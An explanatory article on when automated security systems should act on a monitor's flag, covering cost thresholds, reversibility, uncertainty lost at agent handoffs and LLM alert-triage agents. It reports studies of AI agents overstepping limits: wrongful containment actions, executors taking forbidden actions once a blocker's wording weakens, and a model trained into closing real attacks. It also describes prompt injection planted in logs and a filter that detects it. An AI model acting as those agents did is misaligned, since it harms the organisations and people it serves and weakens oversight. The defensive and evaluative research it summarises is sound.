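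Pausing agent 12 while someone reads the transcript is also an action, and the system would be taking it on the flag alone. Alglave and Cousot's framework can allow this, because whoever applies it decides which claims each action requires. The company could require proof of an unauthorised copy before revoking access, but require for a five-minute pause only that the monitor has raised a flag within the last minute. The flag itself is current evidence for that claim, and the company's policy authorises the pause.

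## The case for letting the cost of a mistake decide

A company that lets its software pause agent 12 on a bare flag, but not revoke the agent's access, already requires more support for actions that would do more harm if mistaken. A wrongful five-minute pause wastes five minutes of the agent's work. Wrongly revoking the agent's access to everything could hold up a software release, and someone would have to restore each permission. People who let the harm of a mistake decide agree with defenders of bare flags that a flag has a measurable chance of being right, but they require that chance to be higher when a mistake would do more harm. A bare flag can then support an action that is easy to undo and would do little harm if mistaken, but usually not one that could do serious or lasting harm.

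### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the flag is right, H the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × H, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > C / H

The left side is the odds that the flag is right. For the hypothetical credentials monitor, whose flags are right 8.7% of the time when thefts are rare, the odds are 95 to 999. Acting is then worthwhile only if a wrongful action does less than about a tenth of the harm that a timely one prevents. At the higher base rate of 1 in 20, the odds are 5 to 1, and a wrongful action may do up to five times that harm. H covers only the harm that the action can still prevent, so if a thief has already emptied the database, H may be close to zero however bad the theft was.

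The same flag can justify an action on one machine and not on another. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, an outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The defender loses the full availability rating by shutting down an application, half of it by restricting the machine's network connections, and the confidentiality rating if an attacker reads data. If a restriction prevents exactly one such read on a machine rated 5 for confidentiality and 2 for availability, the defender loses 1 point to prevent a loss of 5. The restriction is then justified once p, the probability that the flag is correct, exceeds 17%. If the ratings are 1 and 5 instead, the defender loses 2.5 points to prevent a loss of 1, and p must exceed 71%.

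A threshold can also enter a system without anyone choosing it. For *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale trained a small language model to sort alerts. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and closing a real attack lost 1. Sending an attack to a person earned half a point, and sending a harmless alert earned nothing. Under that scoring, closing an alert scores better on average than sending it to a person whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%, a threshold few security teams would choose deliberately. In all six training runs from the same starting model, the model closed more real attacks after training than before. Canale suspects the scoring caused this but could not confirm it. When he raised the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points, which lowers the threshold to 15%, wrongful closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run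 and rose from 68% to 70% in another. Training a model with the right penalties evidently doesn't guarantee that it will act on them.

### Pausing while the evidence arrives

The acting system can also pause the agent briefly while it fetches the transcript. Suppose a theft would cost the company $50,000, a wrongful revocation $10,000, and a pause with a review $50. Suppose also that revocation prevents the whole loss, while a pause allows a tenth of it because the copied password keeps working during the review. If the transcript always shows whether there was a theft, the expected costs are as follows.

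| Choice | If the flag is wrong | If the flag is right | Expected cost at p = 8.7% | At p = 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $50,000 | $4,342 | $41,667 |
| Revoke access at once | $10,000 | $0 | $9,132 | $1,667 |
| Pause, read the transcript, then decide | $50 | $5,050 | $484 | $4,217 |

With these figures, the pause is the cheapest choice for any p between about 0.1% and 66%. Above that range, the company should revoke access immediately, because the $5,000 lost during a review outweighs the risk of a mistake. Below it, even a $50 pause costs more than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

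The result depends on the pause stopping most of the harm. If the thief could do all the damage during the review, the company would pay $50 more than if it had done nothing. The evidence also has to be able to change the decision. If nobody recorded the transcript, p is the same after the pause as before, and the company has only postponed its choice.

Microsoft began testing a hold of this kind in May 2026. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, the automatic isolation ends after a set period, and security staff can release a device sooner. The isolated device stays connected to Microsoft's security service, so analysts keep receiving evidence from it during the hold. Microsoft intends the feature for employees' workstations, where a mistake usually interrupts one person.

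Gathering evidence without a hold is riskier. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out the current guidance of NIST, the US standards agency. They note that some organisations let an attacker continue inside a monitored environment to learn more. They warn that the attacker could use the delay to gain further access or compromise other systems.

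### Matching the evidence to the action

SC Media argues that automated actions in network security should depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. It rejects confidence as the test because even a score of 98% is still an inference. For each action a system might take on a behavioural model's score, it lists the records the system should have first.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Reversible? | Allowed on a score alone? | Records required |
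|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert's priority or tag a machine | Negligible | Yes | Yes | None |
| Queue a session for an analyst | Analyst's time | Yes | Yes | None |
| Block one outside address | Low to moderate | Yes, within a set period | Sometimes | Flow record (who connected to whom, and how much data moved) |
| Quarantine a single computer | Loss of service on it | Partly | No | DNS log of a suspicious lookup, and a flow record of the connection |
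| Isolate a production segment | High, and may spread to dependent systems | Not in time to matter | No | Packet capture or full flow records from several machines |
| Change the route of production traffic | Severe | Only through a separate change process | No | Flow records for all affected addresses, and logs of the site names requested |

SC Media puts revoking the credentials of a shared service account in the same class as isolating a network segment. Each organisation is supposed to adapt the list to its own network, write it down before switching on automated response, and check that it keeps the required records for long enough.

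For actions where a mistake does serious harm, the scheme is stricter than the formula. At a probability of 98% the odds are 49 to 1, so isolating a segment would be justified unless a wrongful isolation did more than 49 times the harm that a correct one prevents. SC Media still rules it out at any level of confidence, and not because it doubts the model's accuracy. The rule makes more sense as a version of the pause calculation. Looking up a flow record may take seconds, and a mistaken outage may last hours, so checking first nearly always does less harm. If the lookup took an hour while ransomware spread, a flat ban could do more damage than the mistakes it prevents. The 03:14 isolation that opens the article is only an illustration, so it can't show whether the ban prevents more damage than it causes.

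The required records may also show that an event happened without showing whether it was malicious. A behavioural model often computes its score from flow records, and rereading them confirms only that the traffic occurred, which was never in doubt. *SecODD* (2026) describes a constructed scenario in which a defence agent sees a critical server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes an account. But the renaming was part of an approved migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use. Any record of the renaming would have supported the agent's mistake, whereas the company's schedule of approved changes would have exposed it. The proposed remedies include requiring two independent signs of ransomware and reducing the agent's authority whenever information about planned changes is missing.

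NIST's guidance is looser than SC Media's. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, which SC Media would not allow on a score alone. But "compromised" implies that someone or something has already established the compromise. Nelson and colleagues also recommend a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, and accounting for known false positives before declaring one. They recommend letting staff choose containment measures manually, and suggest considering whether a measure will last hours, two weeks or permanently. They don't specify which records each action needs, so an organisation could follow both documents by using SC Media's list for that.

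Some designs build the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions into the software. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that may isolate an email or cut off a live session by itself, but needs a person's approval to wipe data or destroy a credential. The system tests each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network before using it, to avoid errors such as quarantining the only working DNS server, and must attach a script that reverses the action.

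*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Its scores, based on 30 recovery records that people labelled by hand, run from 0.90 for rolling back a configuration to 0.10 for a restart. The system combines each score r with the action's blast radius B, an estimate of how much of the service it would affect:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / largest B among the available actions) × (1 − r)

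By default, an action that scores 0.6 or above runs automatically, and any other action goes to a person. A restart with a third of the largest blast radius scores 0.70 and runs. If the same restart has the largest blast radius of the available actions, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person. One weakness is that a damaging action can pass just because the alternatives are worse. The gate also leaves out p, so it treats a flag that is right 9% of the time the same as one that is right 90% of the time.

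### A simulated response team

Canale also simulated the consequences of automated containment. He applied three response policies to a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases. Under human review, a person examined every alert after a delay drawn from a distribution of working hours. The automatic policy isolated the user or machine when confidence was at least 0.8, closed alerts that the model classified as benign and left the rest to people. A strict version raised the isolation threshold to 0.95.

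Human review contained 32 of the 73 cases, with a median time to containment of 28.7 minutes, and required 76 reviews a day. The automatic policy required 6 reviews a day and had a median of 8.9 minutes, but it contained 17 cases, so the two medians describe different sets of attacks. The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, 2 of them wrongful, while the strict version took 14, 1.3 of them wrongful.

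Much of the shortfall in contained cases comes from attacks that the model closed as benign. Closing an alert interrupts nobody, and an analyst could reopen it at any time. But analysts rarely have a reason to look at a closed alert, so a wrongful closure can do as much harm as the attack it hides. By the logic of the threshold, closing an alert should therefore need strong support.

The formula can also be used to compare the two confidence levels. Canale scored a day and a half of activity, over which the strict version made about three fewer isolations, including one fewer wrongful one, so the isolations it skipped had roughly 2 to 1 odds of being right. Skipping them makes sense only if a wrongful isolation does more than twice the harm that a correct one prevents. The harm prevented is only the extra damage that would be done while the case waits for a person. A difference of one wrongful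 isolation is far too small to base a policy on, but a company could run the same comparison on its own records.

The simulated company had 200 employees and about 49 attack cases a day, far more than any real company of that size. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the automatic policy would make about one correct isolation a week and still make two wrongful ones a day, so only about 7% of its isolations would be right. The simulation represented reviewers by a delay, so it can't show how their judgment would hold up over 76 alerts a day. It also didn't estimate the harm from attacks or wrongful isolations, so it can't show which policy a company should prefer. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of high-confidence cases in which a mistake would affect little.

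### When undoing the action leaves the harm

Designers tend to call an action reversible if the system can return to its earlier state. Canale's example of a wrongful isolation is an engineer who loses access while dealing with an incident. The company can restore her access in a minute, but whatever she was repairing stays broken longer. Such cases may be common, because emergency access and bulk migrations are among the harmless activities that look most like an attack, and among the worst to interrupt. If they are, a company that sets C at the average cost of isolating someone will set its threshold too low.

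Physical equipment raises the same problem. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a response agent for industrial networks that decides from six packet counts whether to reboot a live process. The equipment recovers after a reboot, but any batch of product spoiled by the interruption would be lost.

For a person, the harm can outlast the action by years. Someone whose account Meta wrongly suspends over child exploitation may get it back and still have lost customers or have had to explain the accusation to an employer. The total harm from a mistaken but reversible action is therefore the harm per hour, multiplied by the hours until someone reverses it, plus whatever reversal can't repair. A pause that expires after five minutes limits the hours, but a suspension that lasts until an appeal succeeds doesn't. Nor does a one-click reversal script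 if no analyst notices the mistake. A scheme based only on whether an action can be undone would still count the suspension, and any action with such a script, as reversible.

### Small actions in large numbers

Five-minute pauses on the credentials monitor's 999 false flags per 100,000 events would take up 83 hours of agents' working time. The threshold already accounts for this, because the formula includes the harm from each false flag. But the threshold becomes unreliable when the harm from one action depends on how many others are happening. If 20 agents share a job, pausing one of them slows it slightly and pausing all 20 stops it, yet a system that judges each flag separately would approve every pause. A faulty update to the monitor could trigger all 20 at once.

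Cloud computing offers an example outside security. On 20 October 2025, some of Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, had more connection errors than usual from 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. heise online's *AWS Outage* traces the errors to failures of health checks, the automated tests that flag a server as unfit to receive traffic. Taking one failed server out of service does little harm and is easy to reverse. But InfoQ (2025) reports that AWS decided afterwards to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks make it shift traffic between zones.

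A cap like this fits the cost-based view because it treats the fiftieth pause in an hour as more harmful than the first. But it can also delay correct isolations. If ransomware reached 200 machines in ten minutes and the system correctly flagged them all, a cap of 50 isolations would leave 150 connected until a person stepped in.

### Provoked flags

The less evidence an action requires, the easier it is for an attacker to trigger. Suppose a rival learns that one flag is enough to pause an agent for five minutes. The rival could stop the agent's work repeatedly by leaving files that look like credentials where the agent will copy them. The company's estimate of p would also be wrong, because the company measured the false-positive rate before anyone was trying to cause false positives.

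Response agents built on language models have shown little restraint when faced with adversarial evidence. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models of the time as incident responders under these conditions, in 40 episodes each. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrongful containment action in 82.5% of its episodes, Gemini 3 in 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%. Whenever these models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often contained the wrong targets as well. They had fetched trusted evidence about the target before only about four in ten of their containment actions. The error rates count every wrongful containment, whether or not adversarial evidence prompted it, and newer models may do better.

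Attackers can also try to trigger the low-stakes action of closing an alert. In another of Canale's experiments, an attacker program wrote cover stories into fields it controlled, such as a command line that mentioned a repair ticket, and retried after seeing each verdict. Within eight attempts, it got a small commercial model to close 56% of the attack cases that the model would otherwise have left open. A fixed rule that allowed closure only at high confidence and below a set level of risk cut this to 30%.

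A company can require more evidence each time the same target triggers an action. *SecODD* goes further and suspends the agent's authority after repeated false positives on the same class of critical machines. That protects the machines from a faulty monitor, but a patient attacker could provoke false alarms until the suspension took effect and then attack without triggering an automatic response.

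## What a bare flag leaves out, and whether sending more helps

A monitor can send the same words on strong evidence and on weak evidence. Suppose the invented credentials monitor finds a strong match, such as a command that copies a file on the company's list of secrets, in 60% of thefts and 0.05% of harmless events. It finds a weak match, such as a copied file with "key" in its name, in 35% of thefts and 0.95% of harmless events. It sends "copying credentials" either way, so its overall rates are still 95% and 1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise these flags per 100,000 events:

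| What the monitor found | Correct flags | False flags | Likelihood ratio | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 60 | 50 | 1,200 | 55% |
| Weak match | 35 | 949 | 37 | 3.6% |
| Either one (the bare flag) | 95 | 999 | 95 | 8.7% |

The 8.7% is correct as an average, but no individual flag has that probability once the strength of the match is known.

### One bit or a score

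In distributed detection, engineers call a one-bit report a hard decision and a report of the evidence's strength a soft decision. A quantized report lies in between, with a few grades such as "weak" and "strong". Between two servers in one company, a score would add only a few bytes to the message.

A hard decision applies the monitor's threshold to every receiver, whatever a mistake would cost that receiver. At the pause example's costs of $10,000 for a wrongful revocation and $50,000 for a theft, revoking access is worthwhile if the odds of theft are above 0.2. The odds of theft given a bare flag are 0.095, so a company that couldn't get the transcript would never revoke access based on the flag alone. If the company knew the strength of each match, it would revoke access on the 110 strong ones, where the odds are 1.2. This would prevent $3 million in thefts at a cost of $500,000 in wrongful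 revocations.

The receiver cannot tell strong matches from weak ones, because the messages are identical. Raising the monitor's threshold so that it flags only strong matches would suit this company, but a receiver that only pauses agents would then miss 35 thefts it could have interrupted.

A score matters less when the receiver can look at the records. When a pause cost $50 and the transcript settled the question, pausing was the cheapest choice for any probability between about 0.1% and 66%. Both 3.6% and 55% fall in that range, so the company would pause the agent either way.

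In theory, a single number can be enough. If a score is the correct likelihood ratio for theft, the receiver can learn nothing more about theft from the monitor's records. Statisticians call such a number a sufficient statistic. But it is sufficient only for that question and only for the records the monitor used. For example, the receiver can't tell from a score for copying whether anyone authorised the copy.

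Scores from separate monitors also leave out warning signs that appear only when the monitors' data are combined. Suppose one monitor records agent 12 copying a 4.2-megabyte file, and another records a 4.2-megabyte upload to an unknown address a minute later. Each event may be common and get a low score, and neither score reflects the matching sizes, which are the real warning. Abdelkader and colleagues cite a review of vehicle sensors that makes the similar point that combining final outputs keeps a system modular but limits its use of interactions between different kinds of data.

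### Two flags, or one flag twice

Suppose a second flag about agent 12 arrives. If it comes from a monitor with the same error rates, and the two monitors err independently, the receiver multiplies the odds by 95 again, which makes them 9,025 to 999 and raises the probability of theft from 8.7% to 90%. If the second message is a copy of the first, forwarded by a ticketing system under its own name, it would have arrived once the first was sent, whether or not there was a theft. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 8.7%.

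A receiver that mistook the copy for a separate finding would therefore overestimate the probability of theft about tenfold. Including a confidence figure would not prevent this error, because the copy would repeat the same figure. The receiver needs the flag's provenance, including at least identifiers for the original event and the monitor that raised the flag.

Monitors can also be partly dependent. Suppose the second monitor uses the same list of secret files, and so repeats half of the first one's false alarms while still catching 95% of the thefts the first one caught. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and the probability of theft rises to 15%. To notice this, the receiver would have to know what each monitor read and which lists or models it used, and few alerts are likely to include that information.

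### Confidence laundering

Doubt can disappear at a handoff even if nobody decides to leave it out. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine language-model agents that pass work to one another. An agent has to settle on a single search query, command or answer before the next agent can start. The paper describes the sender's state as a probability distribution over possible outputs, and the interface as a function that picks one of them.

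In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent chooses among three search queries. Its probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another, but the interface sends the first query both times. They measure what is lost by the entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The query that arrives has an entropy of zero in both cases. The receiver can estimate how risky the query is, but any estimate based on the query alone must be the same for both. Alglave and Cousot's proof about situations that a guard can't tell apart rests on the same fact.

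Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a shaky decision arrives as a complete command or a neatly filled-in form, and the receiver takes the tidy format as a sign that the content is reliable. A security alert with every field completed could mislead an acting system in the same way. The flag about agent 12 would look the same even if the monitor had barely preferred "copying credentials" to "routine backup".

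In one comparison of several language models acting as receivers, every model was less overconfident when it received a signal of the sender's uncertainty. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the receivers made better decisions, because a receiver that reported low confidence in everything would also score well on overconfidence.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues compared ways of passing on a model's uncertainty. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times with the help of a web search, and they labelled the question uncertain if the answers differed in meaning. A separate predictor then had to identify the uncertain questions from the information passed to it. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random uncertain question above a random certain one, where 0.5 is guessing. The predictor scored 0.618 with the answer alone, 0.667 with a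 numerical score added, 0.785 with a written description of the uncertainty, and 0.874 with the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it produces its words.

So a single number captured little of the uncertainty in this test. However, the predictor was used to detect unstable answers rather than wrong ones, and a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times. The scores also come from one small model and one set of questions.

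The argument against relying on one number is stronger than the evidence from this experiment. A confidence of 0.6 may reflect an unclear request, weak search results or conflicting evidence, and each calls for a different response. The acting system should check agent 12's file if the monitor was unsure whether it was a secret, but search the transcript if the monitor was unsure whether an engineer had asked for the copy. It can't tell from the 0.6 alone which to do. Shi and colleagues accept that a score is adequate when the risk is simple.

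### Passing on the alternatives

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, developed the hidden-state idea into a method for revising a judgment after a handoff. The sender reads some private evidence and passes on a list of candidate answers. Each candidate has a weight and a list of 64 numbers drawn from the sender's hidden state. The receiver never sees the private evidence. It gets new public evidence in stages and updates each candidate as follows:

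new weight ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from the new evidence] × exp(ρ)

Here α sets how much the receiver relies on the new evidence, and ρ is a correction for each candidate. A small trained network computes ρ from the new evidence and what the sender passed on.

The tests covered four sets of questions and two models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. In all eight combinations, LProp gave better answers than four rival methods and was better at ranking its wrong answers as riskier than its right ones. The improvement varied. On mathematics questions, LProp with Mistral answered 58.9% correctly, against 46.8% for the best rival, but with Qwen it answered only one more question correctly out of 314. It also used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than any rival, and on average 61% fewer than a method that has the model reflect in writing on its doubts.

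Shi and colleagues trained LProp's update on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions for each combination, but trained the rivals only where a method required it. Part of LProp's lead may come from that training. Their comparison of LProp with reduced versions of itself, run on Qwen, is a better test of what a handoff should contain. The full version ended with more correct answers on all four sets than a version that passed on only probabilities or one that passed on a 128-token text summary.

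The method has serious practical limits for alerts. The sender has to expose its hidden states, which a vendor's monitor doesn't do through an ordinary interface. Only a receiver fitted to the same model can interpret the numbers. LProp can also only shift weight among the candidates on the sender's list. If that list omits the possibility that agent 12 was moving the password to the vault on request, no later evidence can lead the receiver to that explanation. All the tests used exam-style questions, so the effect on security alerts is unknown.

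### Agents that look up the records

The acting system can gather the evidence itself instead of receiving a richer flag. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave language models an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". They made up the alert, but the logs came from a public dataset of simulated attacks. In the baseline, a model gave its verdict from the alert and a summary of network activity, which listed event counts and the most frequent alert types and addresses. In the full version, the model first chose searches to run on network and login logs from the half hour around the alert. It could answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain".

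The researchers ran four models 100 times on logs from an attack on a web server and 100 times on logs from a quiet period on the same server.

| Model | Attack called malicious, without searches | With searches | Quiet period called benign, without searches | With searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
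| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

Without searches, no model identified the attack. Most of their verdicts were "uncertain", which is the right answer to an alert with so little information, though Gemma answered "benign" every time. With searches, the models found facts such as 286 failed logins to one account from a single address, and they called the quiet period malicious in only 2 of 400 runs.

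The percentages measure only how consistently each model handled two cases, because every run repeated the same attack or the same quiet period. GPT-5-mini also answered "uncertain" on every quiet run, even when it had the logs. Since most alerts are false, a company using GPT-5-mini would still have to send nearly all of them to a person.

Access to records looks less helpful in a larger study. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test built from four days of recorded activity on a simulated company network. It contains 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by an attack. An agent starts with one alert, searches the surrounding logs however it chooses, then dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

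Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent's work, all on the same model, GPT-4.1. The simplest ran at most three searches and decided in one pass. The others searched step by step, took a majority vote over several investigations, reviewed their own verdicts, or wrote and answered checking questions. The simplest did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The version with checking questions used more than six times as many tokens and missed 70.2%.

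Many of the wrongful dismissals followed searches that found nothing. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result shows only that one search had no matches. If the acting system searched agent 12's transcript for "password", it would miss a message in which the engineer had written "move the DB creds". But empty searches explain only part of the problem, because 391 of the 602 wrongful dismissals across the five methods came after the agent had found some records.

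Having the agent review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. The self-reviewing version corrected 16 wrong verdicts and overturned 79 right ones, mostly without looking up anything new. The version with checking questions corrected 25 and overturned 132.

All five agents missed the same 26 attacks. Given their miss rates, they would have shared at most about 17 misses if their errors had been independent. Combining them would therefore not have been like combining independent monitors. The overlap may come from the model they share, or some alerts may have been harder than others.

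Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, in which a Strategist decides what to search for and commits to a verdict that cites specific records. An Adversary sees the verdict and the records, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge then decides or asks for another round of searching. It can close an alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or the search was sufficiently complete. A shared log records whether a search found nothing or failed to run.

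On the same alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods, but most of the extra alerts were real attacks. 218 of its roughly 230 escalations were correct.

The improvement over the earlier methods seems to come mainly from how the Strategist gathers and records evidence, more than from the debate between agents. In a test on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist alone missed the same number of attacks as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated network. On a second simulated network, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks.

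AIDA's performance depended heavily on the model it used. On the 300 alerts, it did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only 9% of the attacks, although it had access to the same logs.

The test also makes it hard to tell how much the logs helped, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A receiver with each rule's track record could have escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest. It would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms and no searches. This would probably fail on a network where harmless traffic triggers the same rules. But the rule's name takes up almost no space, and it can be very informative to a receiver that records the results for each rule.

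AIDA's accuracy on escalated alerts would also drop where attacks are rarer. Its figures imply that it escalates alerts from attacks at about 83 times the rate of other alerts. At that ratio, if 1 alert in 1,000 came from an attack, instead of almost 1 in 5, only about 8% of its escalations would be right.

Elastic reports that correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after it added context. Elastic sells security software and is reporting its own results, so the figure deserves less weight than the two studies, but it is consistent with them.

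### Evidence that an attacker has written

Logs record what attackers do and often what they type. Any language model that reads a log will also read the text an attacker put into a web request or username, and that text may be a prompt injection.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the security company Clone Systems, tested a filter against such text in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. The filter sits between the logs and the model that analyses them. It is itself a series of calls to a language model. It is meant to let through lines that describe an attack, such as a record of a failed login, and block lines that contain instructions for the model.

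Koutidis and colleagues hid 200 hostile prompts in realistic log entries and added 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the filter, the model recognised 25.0% of the hostile entries when asked to classify them. The filter raised this to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one ordinary line, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single desktop-class computer, because an entry that passes requires three model calls in a row. They consider this too slow for immediate control, but it would fit within a five-minute pause.

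Using a small model to select which entries needed the full filter cut the median time to 0.18 seconds but caught only 58.0% of the hostile entries. Adding simple pattern matching before the filter raised detection slightly, to 95.0%, and added no false alarms.

The hostile prompts came mostly from general collections of attempts to make models misbehave, so the 94.5% measures how well the filter spots planted orders, not how often an attacker could get the model to dismiss an alert. The cover stories in Canale's experiments, such as a command line that mentions a repair ticket, contain no orders, so a filter that looks for orders might well let them through. The main model also never analyses a blocked entry, so an attacker could add an obvious order to a log line to try to keep the whole line out of the investigation. That would backfire only if the receiver treated a blocked entry as suspicious.

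Koutidis and colleagues therefore also limit what a deceived model can do. The model can only pick an action from a short list, such as blocking an address or stopping a process, and separate software checks the details and builds the command. In a live exercise, these checks stopped the two kinds of error the model made, which were imprecise targets and drift from the intended action. An attacker might still get the model to choose a permitted action against the wrong target.

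### Volume and private data

An automated investigation costs less than having a person read the records. AIDA took about 13 seconds and 11 cents per alert, so investigating the credentials monitor's 1,094 flags would cost about $120, whereas a person would need 91 hours. At that rate, a large security team that receives tens of thousands of alerts a day would spend thousands of dollars daily, mostly on harmless alerts.

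The amount a model can usefully read is a tighter limit. Eilertsen and colleagues capped each database search at five rows, and the model that gave the verdict received only another model's summary of the results. AIDA's Strategist reads the latest search results in full but only summaries of earlier ones. Even systems built to gather evidence condense it before deciding, and a summary can leave out doubt as easily as a flag can.

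Private data in the logs is a particular concern if another firm hosts the language model. Koutidis and colleagues built a system that sends the model a redacted excerpt, then checks the reply for personal details and network information. But removing internal addresses may also remove the only detail that identifies which computer to isolate.

### Written reasons

A written reason is a compromise between a bare flag and the full record. It is short and readable, and it can state doubts that a score leaves out. Shi and colleagues caution that such explanations depend on phrasing and aren't necessarily calibrated. A language model also generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the verdict. If a separate behavioural model produced the verdict, a language model asked to explain it can only offer a plausible guess.

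One of AIDA's investigations shows how convincing a mistaken reason can be. The alert concerned a successful login to an email account. The Strategist judged it an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because seven logins to the account had come from one address within three minutes, too close together for a person typing. The logins did happen, and a receiver with only this explanation and the confidence score would have had little reason to doubt the verdict. The Adversary, reading the same records, found no failed logins and no connection from outside the company, and suggested that a mail program had been reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert as harmless. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of which were false alarms.

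## Whether errors spread from system to system and can be called back

A flag may pass through several systems before anything acts on it. The credentials monitor might send its flag to a ticketing agent, which writes a summary for a planning agent, which instructs the access system. Any of these systems may catch a wrong flag, pass it on in a form that looks more reliable than the original, or drop a correct one. If the monitor later withdraws the flag, the retraction has to reach every system that received it, including some that the monitor has no record of.

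### Warnings that lose their force

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a correct warning when language-model agents pass work to one another. Each warning was a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. In one task, an agent has to send a redacted summary to a vendor before a deadline, but company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved the summary. Other tasks concerned exports of customer data, changes to audit logs and exceptions to policy.

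In each of the 1,296 episodes, a reviewer with the full records identified the blocker, and a generator then wrote a handoff, such as a summary, a plan or a note. A separate executor, which saw the handoff and the goal but not the policy or the approval records, chose an action from a list. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode and the permissions never changed, so the researchers could trace differences in the outcome to the handoff.

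They measured how often the handoff weakened or lost the blocker, so that it no longer prevented the action, and how often the executor then chose a forbidden action.

| What the handoff did | Blockers weakened or lost | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the blocker in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened the record but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar past case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
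| Fitted the blocker into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the missing approval for someone further along to deal with (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised the record several times in a row (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The weakened blockers often remained visible. In the vendor example, the security review was still in the handoff, but as a formality that could be completed afterwards. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. Something similar could happen to a flag about agent 12. If the monitor's message barred the agent from publishing its code until someone had read the transcript, a planning agent might shorten this to "credentials check outstanding", and the publishing system might treat that as a note rather than a requirement.

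Multihop compression damaged more blockers than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. One likely reason is that many compressed handoffs still named a safe alternative, such as requesting approval. In another condition, the handoffs weakened half of the blockers but always kept the safe alternative, and the executor chose a forbidden action in only 1.4% of episodes.

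Sun and colleagues also repaired damaged handoffs one piece at a time. Without repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Stating which approval was missing reduced the rate only to 73.4%, so a receiver can know the reason for a warning and still not treat it as a reason to stop. Naming who could grant the approval reduced the rate to 21.9%, naming a safe alternative reduced it to 10.9%, and a label saying that the work must stop reduced it to zero.

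In a stricter comparison, the researchers ran each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two executors. Restoring the full description of the blocker cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0.0% and raised the share of runs in which the executor recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%. When the researchers instead left the handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective.

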